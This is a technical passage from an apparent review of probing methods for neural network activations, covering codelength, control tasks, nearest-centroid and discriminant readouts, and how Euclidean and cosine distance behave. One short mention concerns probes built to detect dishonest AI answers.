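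Their other version, the variational code, adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the bits needed to encode the labels. Its results agreed closely with the online code's. The table gives results for ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds word vectors that do not depend on context, and "control" refers to Hewitt and Liang's random tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, control tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, control tags (kilobits) |
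|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones. A word's real tag can depend on context, which layer 0 lacks, but its arbitrary tag never does. The code is still much longer for the arbitrary tags, because the probe has to learn them one word at a time. Voita and Titov varied the size and depth of the probe across ten settings. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

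The two measures rank the contextual layers differently for part of speech. Selectivity is higher at layer 2 in these results too, by 7.9 to 5.6, but the code for the real tags is shorter at layer 1. Codelength seems the better measure of how easily a probe can learn the real tags, because layer 2's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower score on the control task. But codelength does not resolve Hewitt and Liang's suspicion, since easy access to word identity could also shorten the code.

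Codelength also separates trained networks from randomly initialized ones. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random weights, accuracy on a larger tagging dataset fell only from 97.8% to 95.7% at layer 1, but the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Accuracy is more sensitive here than it looks, since the error rate nearly doubled.

### Is a better probe simply a better measurement?

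Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue against restricting probes at all. In their view, probing aims to estimate the mutual information between label and activation. A probe's average loss equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activation is known, plus a penalty for the probe's imperfections. The penalty is never negative, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. They therefore consider it a false choice to ask whether a layer encodes the structure or the probe has "just learned the task."

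They also object to penalising memorisation, because remembering words is part of knowing a language. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at remembering words.

They note that, if different sentences always produce different activations, their argument implies that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that this condition holds for standard transformer language models. For any property of the text, a perfect probe with access to all token positions would therefore score the same at every layer, and its scores would describe the language but give no information about the network.

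Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more BERT's activations reveal about part of speech than word vectors that ignore context. The true difference cannot be negative, since the activations also determine the word. Yet the estimate was positive in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −4.2% of the total uncertainty. Even the best of 50 trained probes for each estimate missed some of the information because the data were finite. The researchers accept that activations may make grammar easier to extract, and recommend that future work define ease of extraction properly.

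For layer-wise curves, that concession answers most of the objection from Pimentel and colleagues. Researchers want to explain why the class is easier to read out at some layers than at others, so a limit on the probe is part of what they are measuring. Usable-information measures set that limit by specifying which readouts are allowed, and description-length measures set it by counting the effort needed to find one. Pimentel and colleagues are still right that calling a probe "simple" does not define ease of access.

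### Labels that travel with something else

None of these controls protects against a label that correlates with another property. Suppose that 90% of the positive texts in a collection are long and 90% of the negative ones are short. A probe that detects only length scores 90% on held-out texts from the same collection. It also has high selectivity and a short code, and if training made length easier to read, it clearly outperforms a probe on a random network. On a test set where half of each class is long, it scores 50%. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

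*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how standard probing practice can produce a misleading score. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer language model, 250 problems from each of three benchmarks, one meant to test deductive reasoning, one inductive and one abductive (choosing the best explanation). Linear probes for the type of reasoning started near chance, improved with depth and reached 100% at layer 32. The paper attributes this accuracy to task format, so the improvement with depth is not good evidence that the model gradually works out what kind of reasoning a problem needs.

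The probe for reasoning type scored 100%, but each type came from a single benchmark, so a probe for the benchmark has the same labels and also scored 100%. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout. The abductive problems offer two answers and the others four, so a rule that only counts the answers could get two thirds of the labels right. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3% for their answer-counting rule, which is too low for the best such rule. With the two-answer benchmark removed, a probe still distinguished the other two almost perfectly.

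Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever the benchmark's identity, the number of answers and the length of the response could predict about the activations. Probe accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because each benchmark corresponds to exactly one reasoning type. Removing benchmark identity also removes reasoning type, so accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model did distinguish the types. They acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal, and leave for later a version that removes only answer count and response length. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence that the model distinguishes reasoning types. Testing whether it does would require problems of all three types in the same format and on the same subjects.

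Where researchers cannot balance the data this way, they can check how well surface features alone predict the class. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which follows probe accuracy during a language model's training, requires one of its probes to beat a classifier based only on weighted word counts by at least 10 points. A S and colleagues ran their probes on standard chemical descriptors of each molecule, with no network involved, after dropping any descriptor that defined the property being probed.

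Holding out whole groups of examples is a stricter test. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models arithmetic problems with several steps and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one in some copies. Probes distinguished corrupted copies from clean ones with scores above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. To rule out familiarity with particular problems, Goel and colleagues tested the probes on problems that had been left out of the fitting in all their versions. They also fitted probes to four kinds of error, such as answers off by one, and tested them on a fifth, such as answers ten times too large. They report that the probes still detected the errors in both tests.

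They also note that the score at the last token was exactly 0.5 before the first layer and rose by about 0.4 in that layer, and infer that the signal comes from computation rather than token identity. This is weaker evidence than the held-out error types, because attention could produce the same jump by copying surface traces of the wrong number to the last position. Sahoo and colleagues' curve could rise from near chance in the same way, since all their prompts ended with the same words.

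## The nearest-centroid readout: a stricter test than linear separability

Most of the controls described so far are needed because training can set a linear probe's weights freely. The nearest-centroid readout has no weights to train. It picks the class whose average activation is closest, so once a researcher has chosen the layer and the distance measure, the class averages determine every prediction.

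### Distance to an average is a linear score

Let h be an activation and c_k the centroid of class k. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, the readout picks the class with the smallest ‖h − c_k‖², which expands to

‖h − c_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2c_k·h + ‖c_k‖²

The term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class wins. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the smallest distance into the largest score:

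s_k = c_k·h − ½‖c_k‖²

The nearest-centroid score has the same form as a linear probe's score, with each class's centroid as its weights and minus half the centroid's squared length as its bias. Without the bias, the readout would choose classes with long centroids too often, because their dot products are large.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) give the same expansion with both terms doubled in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. They trained networks to classify by distance to class averages in the last layer, so the nearest-centroid readout of that layer is also the networks' native readout. Most classifiers have a separately trained output layer instead.

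In the earlier example of the disconnected unit, the centroids were (0.2, 0) for class A and (0.8, 1) for class B. The scores are therefore 0.2u − 0.02 for A and 0.8u + v − 0.82 for B, and the readout picks B when 0.6u + v is above 0.8. The boundary between the classes crosses the line between the centroids at its midpoint, at right angles.

The nearest-centroid readout is one particular linear rule, so the best possible linear readout is always at least as accurate, as Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) point out in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*. A fitted probe can be less accurate than the nearest-centroid readout if it was trained on too few examples.

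In the small XOR network, the nearest-centroid readout fails on a layer where the classes are linearly separable. The hidden layer maps both "differ" inputs to (1, 0) and the two "same" inputs to (0, 0) and (2, 1), so the "differ" centroid is (1, 0) and the "same" centroid is (1, 0.5). The point (0, 0) is at distance 1 from the "differ" centroid and 1.12 from the "same" centroid, so the readout misclassifies it. The readout's accuracy is therefore 75%, while the network classifies all four inputs correctly from the same layer.

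Fixed weights also make the readout less able to fit arbitrary labels, though it can still do so better than chance. If 8,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions are scattered equally in all directions and labelled by coin toss, a linear probe could almost certainly fit all of them, as Cover's theorem implies. The nearest-centroid readout would get about 76% of them right, because each activation pulls its own class average slightly towards itself. Leaving the example being classified out of the averages removes this advantage.

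### An example in which the two readouts disagree

Suppose a layer has two units and its inputs come from two equally common classes, with centroids at (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Within each class, the units vary independently and normally, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1. The activations form two long, thin streaks, one just above the other.

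The midpoint between the centroids is the origin and their difference is (2, 1), so the nearest-centroid readout predicts the first class when 2h₁ + h₂ is positive. For examples of that class, this sum has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 20. The mean is only 0.125 standard deviations above the threshold, so the readout is right 55% of the time. For example, it misclassifies the activation (−8, 0.5), which clearly belongs to the upper streak, because the squared distance is 81 to the correct centroid and 50 to the other one.

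A linear probe can classify inputs by the sign of the second unit alone. The class means on that unit are five standard deviations from zero, so the probe makes about three errors per ten million inputs.

Both scores are correct. The probe finds a direction that separates the classes, but the line through the two class averages separates them poorly because other variation along that line is large compared with the difference between the classes. The low centroid score doesn't mean that later layers would separate the classes poorly.

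The centroid score also depends on the scale of each unit, which can change without affecting the network's output. If the second unit's values were 100 times larger and the weights applied to it 100 times smaller, the output would stay the same, but the centroid score would rise from 55% to nearly 100%.

Collecting more labeled examples would not help. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) derives the limit that accuracy approaches as the averages become exact. This limit depends on half the distance between the centroids, divided by the scatter along the line joining them. Here that ratio is 0.125, so the error stays at 45%.

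Scatter perpendicular to the line through the centroids does not reduce the readout's accuracy. If the centroids were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each class had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the first axis and 10 on the second, the readout would be almost perfect, even though a typical activation would be several times further from its own centroid than the centroids are from each other. Luthra and colleagues therefore measure only the variance along the line, divided by the squared distance between the centroids. This ratio is 16 in the 55% example and 0.0025 in this one.

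In image networks trained without labels, Luthra and colleagues found that the ratio fell substantially during training, even where the total scatter within classes stayed large. So although the centroid readout is a stricter test than a linear probe, a high centroid score doesn't show that each class forms a tight cluster. Neural collapse, in which classes form tight clusters, is one way a layer can reach a high score.

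### Discriminant analysis and the mass-mean probe

The nearest-centroid readout works in the 55% example if we measure distance relative to within-class scatter. Dividing each unit by its within-class standard deviation moves the centroids to (0.1, 5) and (−0.1, −5) and makes the standard deviation 1 on both axes. The nearest centroid is then almost always the right one.

Units in real layers vary together, so dividing them one by one is not enough. Whitening multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, averaged over the classes. Afterwards the average within-class scatter is the same in every direction. The squared distance to a centroid becomes (h − c_k)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − c_k), and the same expansion as before gives the score

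s_k = c_kᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½c_kᵀΣ⁻¹c_k

For equally common classes, this is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. With two classes, its weight vector points along Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the centroids.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) uses the signal-to-noise ratio w·δ / √(wᵀΣw) to put any weight vector w on a common scale. Fisher's direction maximizes this ratio. In the 55% example, the ratio is 0.25 for the difference between the centroids and 10 for Fisher's direction.

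Discriminant analysis also fixes the XOR case. The "same" examples vary only along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and the "differ" examples do not vary at all, so Σ has no inverse. Adding a very small constant to its diagonal makes it invertible. The resulting rule is very close to the network's own, which predicts "differ" when h₁ − 2h₂ exceeds 0.5.

Choosing a distance means assuming a shape for the classes. As Snell and colleagues explain, squared Euclidean distance corresponds to round Gaussian clouds. If the clouds are also equally wide and the classes equally common, no readout can beat the nearest centroid. Discriminant analysis allows the clouds to be stretched, provided that all classes share the same stretch. It requires estimating the covariance matrix Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries for a layer of 4,096 numbers. The estimate has no inverse if there are fewer examples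 than dimensions.

Standardising each unit by its overall mean and standard deviation takes less computation. It brings the 55% example close to 100%, but only because the streaks run parallel to one unit's axis. If they ran diagonally across both axes, the score would stay at 55%. A published centroid score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers scaled the activations.

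Language-model research often uses a probe closely related to the nearest-centroid readout. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Their mass-mean probe subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, θ = c₊ − c₋, and computes the probability of "true" as σ(θ·h), where σ is the logistic function. They note that a second version, σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), coincides with discriminant analysis.

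The first version has the same direction as the nearest-centroid readout but a different threshold. Its boundary is θ·h = 0, as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) states for a probe that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. This boundary passes through the origin, whereas the nearest-centroid boundary passes through the midpoint between the centroids. The two boundaries coincide only if both centroids are the same distance from the origin, as they are when a researcher subtracts the midpoint from every activation.

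For the disconnected unit, the mass-mean rule predicts B whenever 0.6u + v is above zero. This misclassifies the ten A inputs with u = 1, so the rule scores 90%, compared with 100% for the nearest-centroid readout. The threshold does not affect measures based only on how a probe ranks examples.

Marks and Tegmark had a reason to prefer plain averages even where a fitted probe might classify better. Suppose a layer represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two directions are not perpendicular. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a two-class linear probe, tilts its weights to cancel the unrelated property. The difference between the class averages still points along the truth direction, because the unrelated property averages out. For classifying new data from the same distribution, Marks and Tegmark propose the Σ⁻¹ correction, which also tilts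 the weights.

If tilted weights depend on the scatter in the original data, their performance should drop more when the data change. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives some support for this. It compares the two kinds of probe on four language models answering medical questions written in different styles. The differences were mostly small, but in one style the difference-of-means probe ranked examples better in all four models, by an average of 0.070 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because this result comes from only one style, it is weak evidence for a general advantage.

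### How far centroids fall short in real networks

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) compared the two readouts on 36 trained networks. The vision networks sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 classes, and the audio networks sorted sound clips into 310. The language models read short children's stories, and the class was one of 320 content words, with forms such as "say" and "said" merged.

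For autoregressive models, which predict each word from the preceding text, Avidan and colleagues used the activation just before the word. For bidirectional models, which see the text on both sides, they hid the word and used the activation at its position. They mostly read the final layer, but for autoregressive models they used the layer with the best centroid accuracy, which was one to three layers before the final one.

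They standardised every unit and scaled each centroid to length 1. They then assigned each activation to the class whose centroid had the largest dot product with it, which is equivalent to using cosine distance. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine (a linear classifier that seeks the widest margin between classes) on 90% of the examples and tested both readouts on the rest.

| Networks | Number | Mean centroid accuracy (%) | Lead of the trained readout (points) | Correlation across classes |
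|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 15 | 81.2 | 4.7 | 0.87 |
| Audio | 3 | 61.3 | 8.8 | 0.82 |
| Autoregressive language | 14 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 0.76 |
| Bidirectional language | 4 | 71.5 | 12.1 | 0.58 |

The last column shows how closely the two readouts agreed about which classes were easy. Avidan and colleagues describe the gap between the readouts as small, especially in vision and in autoregressive models. It looks larger as a share of the centroid readout's errors, since the trained readout made roughly a quarter fewer errors in vision and two fifths fewer in the bidirectional models. They do not determine what extra structure the trained readout uses in the bidirectional models. The gaps might also have been different without standardisation.

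The trained readout's lead over the centroids differed with how the vision networks were trained, which the average doesn't show. In the three networks trained on labelled images, the lead was between −0.5 and 1.6 points, so the centroids did about as well. In the twelve trained by other methods, it ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. Training a network to classify seems to arrange its last layer to suit centroids, so agreement between the two readouts is less surprising in networks trained that way.

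#### Rotating the scatter

Avidan and colleagues then asked what causes the centroid readout's errors. Their main test used the largest version of DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. They split each activation into its class centroid and a remainder, x = c_k + δx. For each class, they drew a random rotation, applied it to that class's remainders, and added the centroid back.

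The rotation leaves the centroids in place and preserves each activation's distance from its centroid and from other activations of the same class. It changes only how the scatter lines up with the centroids. Average accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%.

The typical remainder in this network is about 1.5 times as long as the centroid. A random rotation spreads it over all 4,096 dimensions, so its standard deviation along any one direction is about 1.5/√4,096, or 0.023 centroid lengths. Before the rotation, the standard deviation towards a class's strongest rival averaged about 0.18 centroid lengths, roughly eight times what chance would suggest.

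For any one class, only a few rival classes affect accuracy much. When Avidan and colleagues restricted the choice to the true class and its six strongest rivals, accuracy was within 3% of its value with all 1,000 classes. The strongest rivals of "leopard" included "snow leopard", "jaguar" and "cheetah", while those of "king crab" included "plate", presumably because crabs and plates often appear in the same photograph.

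Total scatter predicts accuracy much less well. Among 89 classes with nearly the same scatter relative to centroid length, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. In the Qwen3 family of language models, scatter grew slightly from the smallest model to the largest, while centroid accuracy rose from 41% to 57%.

Some of the scatter helps classification. Avidan and colleagues stretched the remainders, without rotating them, until the centroids contributed almost nothing to the activations. Accuracy fell to 39%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, because activations vary more along their own class's centroid than along most others. When they also rotated the remainders, the same stretching reduced accuracy to chance.

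Avidan and colleagues call this evidence causal. That is true for the readout, because changing one property of the activations eliminated its errors. But they edited stored activations and gave them only to the readout, without putting them back into the network to see whether its output changed. The experiment therefore explains why the readout misclassifies examples, but does not show whether the network uses centroids or is hampered by the same scatter. The edit also requires the true class of every example, so a later layer that receives only the activation could not perform it.

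#### Centroid accuracy by layer

In the DINOv3 transformers, centroid accuracy was highest at the final layer, after a plateau in the largest model. In autoregressive language models, it peaked slightly before the final layer. In the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 52.1% at layer 58 to 56.6% at layer 61, then fell to 47.0% at the final layer, 64. Total scatter shrank throughout, so it can't explain both the rise and the fall. The ratio between scatter along a class's own centroid and scatter along its strongest competing class's centroid did follow accuracy, peaking at layer 61 and reaching its lowest value at layer 64.

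The model computes its prediction from layer 64, using output weights that were fitted to that layer during training. The fall in the centroid curve is therefore not good evidence that layer 64 no longer contains information about the word.

Sorscher and colleagues examined why nearest-centroid accuracy rises with depth in several image classifiers. They estimated centroids from five examples per class and tested them on pairs of classes that the networks had not been trained on. The error fell fairly steadily with depth. In the early layers, it fell because the scatter around the centroids spread over more directions and overlapped less with the line between them. In the last few layers, it fell because the centroids moved further apart, even though the overlap grew slightly. Equal gains in accuracy at two depths can therefore come from different changes in the activations.

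### When labelled examples are scarce

With a few labels, the nearest-centroid readout can do as well as any alternative. Sorscher and colleagues tested it on the last layer of ResNet-50, again with pairs of unfamiliar classes. It was right 92.0% of the time after one example of each class and 98.6% after five. On an untrained copy of the network, its accuracy was 56% with five examples of each class, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

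Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, report that support vector machines and nearest-neighbour rules did no better than the centroid readout in such tests. With five examples per class in 2,048 dimensions, infinitely many boundaries separate the examples perfectly, and the data give little basis for choosing among them. The class averages fix the direction of the centroid readout. Errors in those averages are random and spread over many dimensions, so only a small part of them can change a decision.

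Sorscher and colleagues derive a formula that shows when this advantage ends. More examples reduce the errors from imprecise averages, but not the errors from scatter along the line between centroids. With enough examples, a probe can learn to avoid that scatter. So when layers are compared, part of the gap between the two readouts may reflect the number of labeled examples.

Unequal numbers of examples can also bias the readout toward the larger class. A centroid estimated from m examples has a random error that adds, on average, v/m to its squared distance from any new activation, where v is the class's total variance. With one positive example and 1,750 negative ones, this adds almost v more to the positive centroid's squared distance than to the negative centroid's, so the readout favours the negative class. Subtracting an estimate of v/m from each squared distance would correct this,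 but a single example is not enough to estimate v.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this kind of imbalance because cases of AI misbehaviour may be rare while normal behaviour is plentiful. They trained several types of probe on one to ten positive examples to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. One type of probe scored an activation by its cosine similarity to the positive centroid minus its cosine similarity to the negative centroid.

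Using all available negative examples, rather than equal numbers of negatives and positives, improved ranking scores by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These figures average the five best probes, so they support using many negatives but are weak evidence about centroids in particular. Tyagi and Heimersheim left mass-mean probes and discriminant analysis for future work.

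Tyagi and Heimersheim also added spam emails written by a language model to the few real ones. Ordinary linear probes improved moderately, but the centroid probes became much worse as the share of synthetic emails grew. They suggest that the synthetic emails were too similar to one another and pulled the class average away from real spam.

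## Euclidean or cosine distance: when the choice changes the answer

Researchers using a nearest-centroid readout need to state how they measure distance, and most use either Euclidean or cosine distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between an activation and a centroid. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, measured at the origin, where every unit is zero. An activation can be nearest to one centroid by Euclidean distance and to another by cosine distance, so the same activations can produce two different accuracy curves.

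### Two rules and one change of answer

As the previous section derived, the Euclidean rule picks the class with the largest c_k·h − ½‖c_k‖². The cosine rule picks the class with the largest

cos(h, c_k) = c_k·h / (‖h‖ ‖c_k‖)

The activation's own length ‖h‖ is the same positive number for every class, so it never affects which class wins. Without it, the score is

c_k·h / ‖c_k‖

Scaling the centroids to length 1 and choosing the class with the largest dot product gives the same predictions as the cosine rule, even if the activations keep their original lengths. The scores are linear in the activation h, with no bias term, so the best linear readout is always at least as accurate as the cosine rule.

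If all centroids have the same length r, the Euclidean scores are c_k·h − ½r² and the cosine scores are c_k·h / r. Both rank the classes by c_k·h, so the two rules agree on every input. Zhe, Chen and Yan (2018), in *Directional Statistics-based Deep Metric Learning for Image Classification and Retrieval*, give the special case in which activations and centroids all have length 1 and the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(h, c_k).

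Scaling only the activations to length 1 does not give the centroids length 1, because the average of the scaled activations is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way. If half of a class's scaled activations point 60° to one side of the centroid and half point 60° to the other, the centroid has length 0.5. Zhe and colleagues therefore also rescale each centroid to length 1.

The two rules disagree when the centroids are A = (1, 0) and B = (4, 3) and the activation is h = (2, 0.9). The squared distances are 1.81 to A and 8.41 to B, so the Euclidean rule picks A. The direction of h is 24° from A's and 13° from B's, which gives cosine similarities of 0.91 and 0.98, so the cosine rule picks B.

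The table shows how the two choices respond to simple changes.

| Change | A | B | h | Euclidean choice | Cosine choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (2, 0.9) | A | B |
| Make h 1.5 times as long | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (3, 1.35) | B | B |
| Subtract the mean of the two centroids | (−1.5, −1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−0.5, −0.6) | A | A |
| Subtract the mean activation, if 90% of examples are A | (−0.3, −0.3) | (2.7, 2.7) | (0.7, 0.6) | A | B |
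| Add 1,000 to every first coordinate | (1001, 0) | (1004, 3) | (1002, 0.9) | A | A |

The second row changes only the length of h, which can affect the Euclidean choice but not the cosine one. The last three rows move the origin by subtracting a vector t from every activation and centroid. This doesn't affect the Euclidean choice, because (h − t) − (c_k − t) = h − c_k, but it can affect the cosine choice because it changes the angles between the activations and the centroids.

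### What centring does and does not fix

Centring means subtracting the same average from every activation. *SimpleShot* (2019), which classifies images from a few labelled examples, notes that centring leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can matter once the vectors are scaled to length 1.

With two classes, centring on the midpoint between the centroids, (c_A + c_B)/2, always makes the rules agree. Subtracting the midpoint turns the centroids into d and −d, where d = (c_A − c_B)/2. These have equal length, so the argument above applies to every input.

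The proof requires centring on the midpoint between the centroids, which differs from the average over all examples when one class is more common. In the table's fourth row, 90% of the examples are A, so the average lies close to A's centroid. After centring on that average, the centroids point in opposite directions, so the cosine boundary passes through the average rather than the midpoint. The cosine rule therefore assigns everything between the average and the midpoint, including h, to the rarer class B.

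The proof also fails for three or more classes. Suppose the centroids are (−4, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), whose mean is zero. The second and third point in the same direction, so the Euclidean rule can separate them but the cosine rule cannot. With three or more classes, centring makes the two rules agree only if the centred centroids have equal length, as they do under neural collapse.

### Why the rules diverge in real layers

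#### Activation length

Activations in a transformer's residual stream tend to get longer with depth, because each block adds its output to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of this growth. If L contributions each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the expected squared length of their sum is L, so the length is about √L. If they all pointed the same way, the length would be L. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes nearly linear growth early in training, when the layers' outputs point roughly in the direction of the original token vector.

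Euclidean and cosine distance can pick different classes when some classes or tokens have longer activations than others. If every activation at a layer became ten times as long, every distance would grow tenfold and every angle would stay the same, so neither rule would change its answer. For a network with 32 blocks and two updates per block, the simple model gives an activation length of 8 if the updates are unrelated and 64 if they are fully aligned, so moderate differences in alignment could make some centroids much longer than others.

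The better choice depends on whether an activation's length carries information about its class. If length varies for reasons unrelated to the label, the Euclidean rule can assign a short activation to a class with a short centroid, even when the activation's direction fits another class better. The cosine rule avoids this error, but it also ignores length when length helps distinguish the classes.

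#### A shared offset

Activations at one layer often share a large average vector, or offset. They then all point in nearly the same direction from the origin, and the small angles between them depend almost only on their positions perpendicular to the offset. When the offset is large enough, the cosine rule almost always picks the same class as a Euclidean rule that ignores differences along the offset. In the last row of the table, the choice depends almost entirely on the second coordinate, where 0.9 is closer to 0 than to 3.

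Both cosines in that row exceed 0.99999. So a layer may still separate the classes well even when every activation has a cosine near 1 with every centroid. The cosine rule loses only the class information that lies along the offset.

#### A few very large coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributed to the cosine between random pairs of tokens in four language models, each with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of it. In its final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

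A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every cosine without changing which pairs are most alike. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the coordinates that contributed most to the cosine and measured how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining coordinates explained. When they removed one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the rest explained only 5%. When they removed three from GPT-2's final layer, the rest explained 23%. When they removed one from Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector, the rest explained 99.8%.

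Euclidean distance has the same problem, and Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions about it. The squared distance between two random activations is, on average, twice the sum of the coordinates' variances. If 767 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 0.77, they contribute about 909 in total, while one more coordinate with a standard deviation of 30 would contribute 1,800.

These results concern pairs of tokens, so they do not directly measure centroid accuracy. If all classes have the same average in the large coordinate, it adds the same amount to every squared Euclidean distance and cannot change which centroid is nearest. Under the cosine rule, a shared nonzero average cancels only if the centroids also have the same length. The coordinate does more harm when its average happens to differ between classes. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these coordinates often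 responded to full stops and to the first position in the text, so this harm is especially likely when classes differ in punctuation or position.

Such coordinates can distort comparisons between layers. Earlier work compared the cosine similarity between word representations with human similarity ratings and concluded that the last layers represent meaning poorly. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised every coordinate and found that the later layers then matched the ratings at least as well as the middle ones, so the apparent decline was largely due to the similarity measure. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest coordinates also varied greatly.

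Newer language models have more extreme values, but only at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these "massive activations" appear in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes them as nearly constant across most intermediate layers.

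Massive activations usually have little effect on a readout applied only to the last token, but they do affect one applied to the average over all tokens. Suppose one coordinate is 1,500 at the first token and near zero elsewhere. Its average is 30 in a text of 50 tokens and 15 in a text of 100, so the average activation depends strongly on text length. This dependence can appear abruptly at one layer. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the onset to one feed-forward step, which produces the massive values when a single entry of its input passes a threshold. The layer-by-layer curve for a nearest-centroid readout on averaged tokens could bend at that layer even if the class information had not changed.

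### What normalisation layers imply

Most current language models normalise the residual stream before each block. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. LayerNorm does the same, but first subtracts the mean of the entries and finally adds a learned constant to each one. With either method, a vector h and its double, 2h, give the block practically the same input.

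*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that what the next block computes depends far more on an activation's direction than on its scale. This is an argument for a readout that ignores the length of h, as the cosine rule does. Length still has some effect, because the block adds its update to the unnormalised vector, and the same update turns a short vector more than a long one.

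LayerNorm discards the original length of an activation h, but this does not justify dividing by the length of each centroid, as cosine distance does. A Euclidean readout on normalised activations also ignores the original length of h, but its centroids can still differ in length. LayerNorm also does not determine where the origin should be. It subtracts one number from all entries of a single activation, whereas centring subtracts an average activation computed over many examples, so an offset shared across examples can survive LayerNorm. The next layer can compensate for that offset with its bias terms, which the cosine rule lacks.

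A coordinate with a learned gain near zero contributes little to the block's input, but a cosine on the raw residual stream gives it full weight. Applying the network's normalisation, including the gains, before computing centroids gives a closer match to what the block receives. Even then, the block's weights may project out directions that affect the distance.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also affect the models' predictions. They set each coordinate to zero in turn in the last four layers and measured how much the predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. This mismatch was smaller in BERT. They zeroed each coordinate by setting its gain and constant in the normalisation step to zero, so its original value still affected how that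 step scaled the other coordinates. The test could not detect any effect of this scaling on the predictions.

Editing the residual stream itself can have a much larger effect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* recounts that setting massive activations to zero severely damages a model, while replacing them with their average does little harm. The network depends on those values even though they carry almost no information about the specific input. A coordinate's size, the information it carries about the class and the network's dependence on it are separate properties.

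Many image networks do not normalise each activation separately. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which at test time applies a fixed shift and scale to each channel, so differences in length can reach the next layer. The small XOR network has no normalisation, and it predicts "differ" when h₁ − 2h₂ exceeds 0.5. Shrinking the activation (1, 0) to (0.4, 0) keeps its direction but changes the prediction to "same". For such networks, a readout that ignores length discards information the later layers can use.

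In theory, angles matter somewhat even without normalisation. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that layers that apply random weights and then set negative values to zero shrink the distance between two points more when the angle between them is small. They conjecture that training changes which angles matter and the origin they should be measured from. If so, angles measured from the raw origin of a trained layer may not be the relevant ones.

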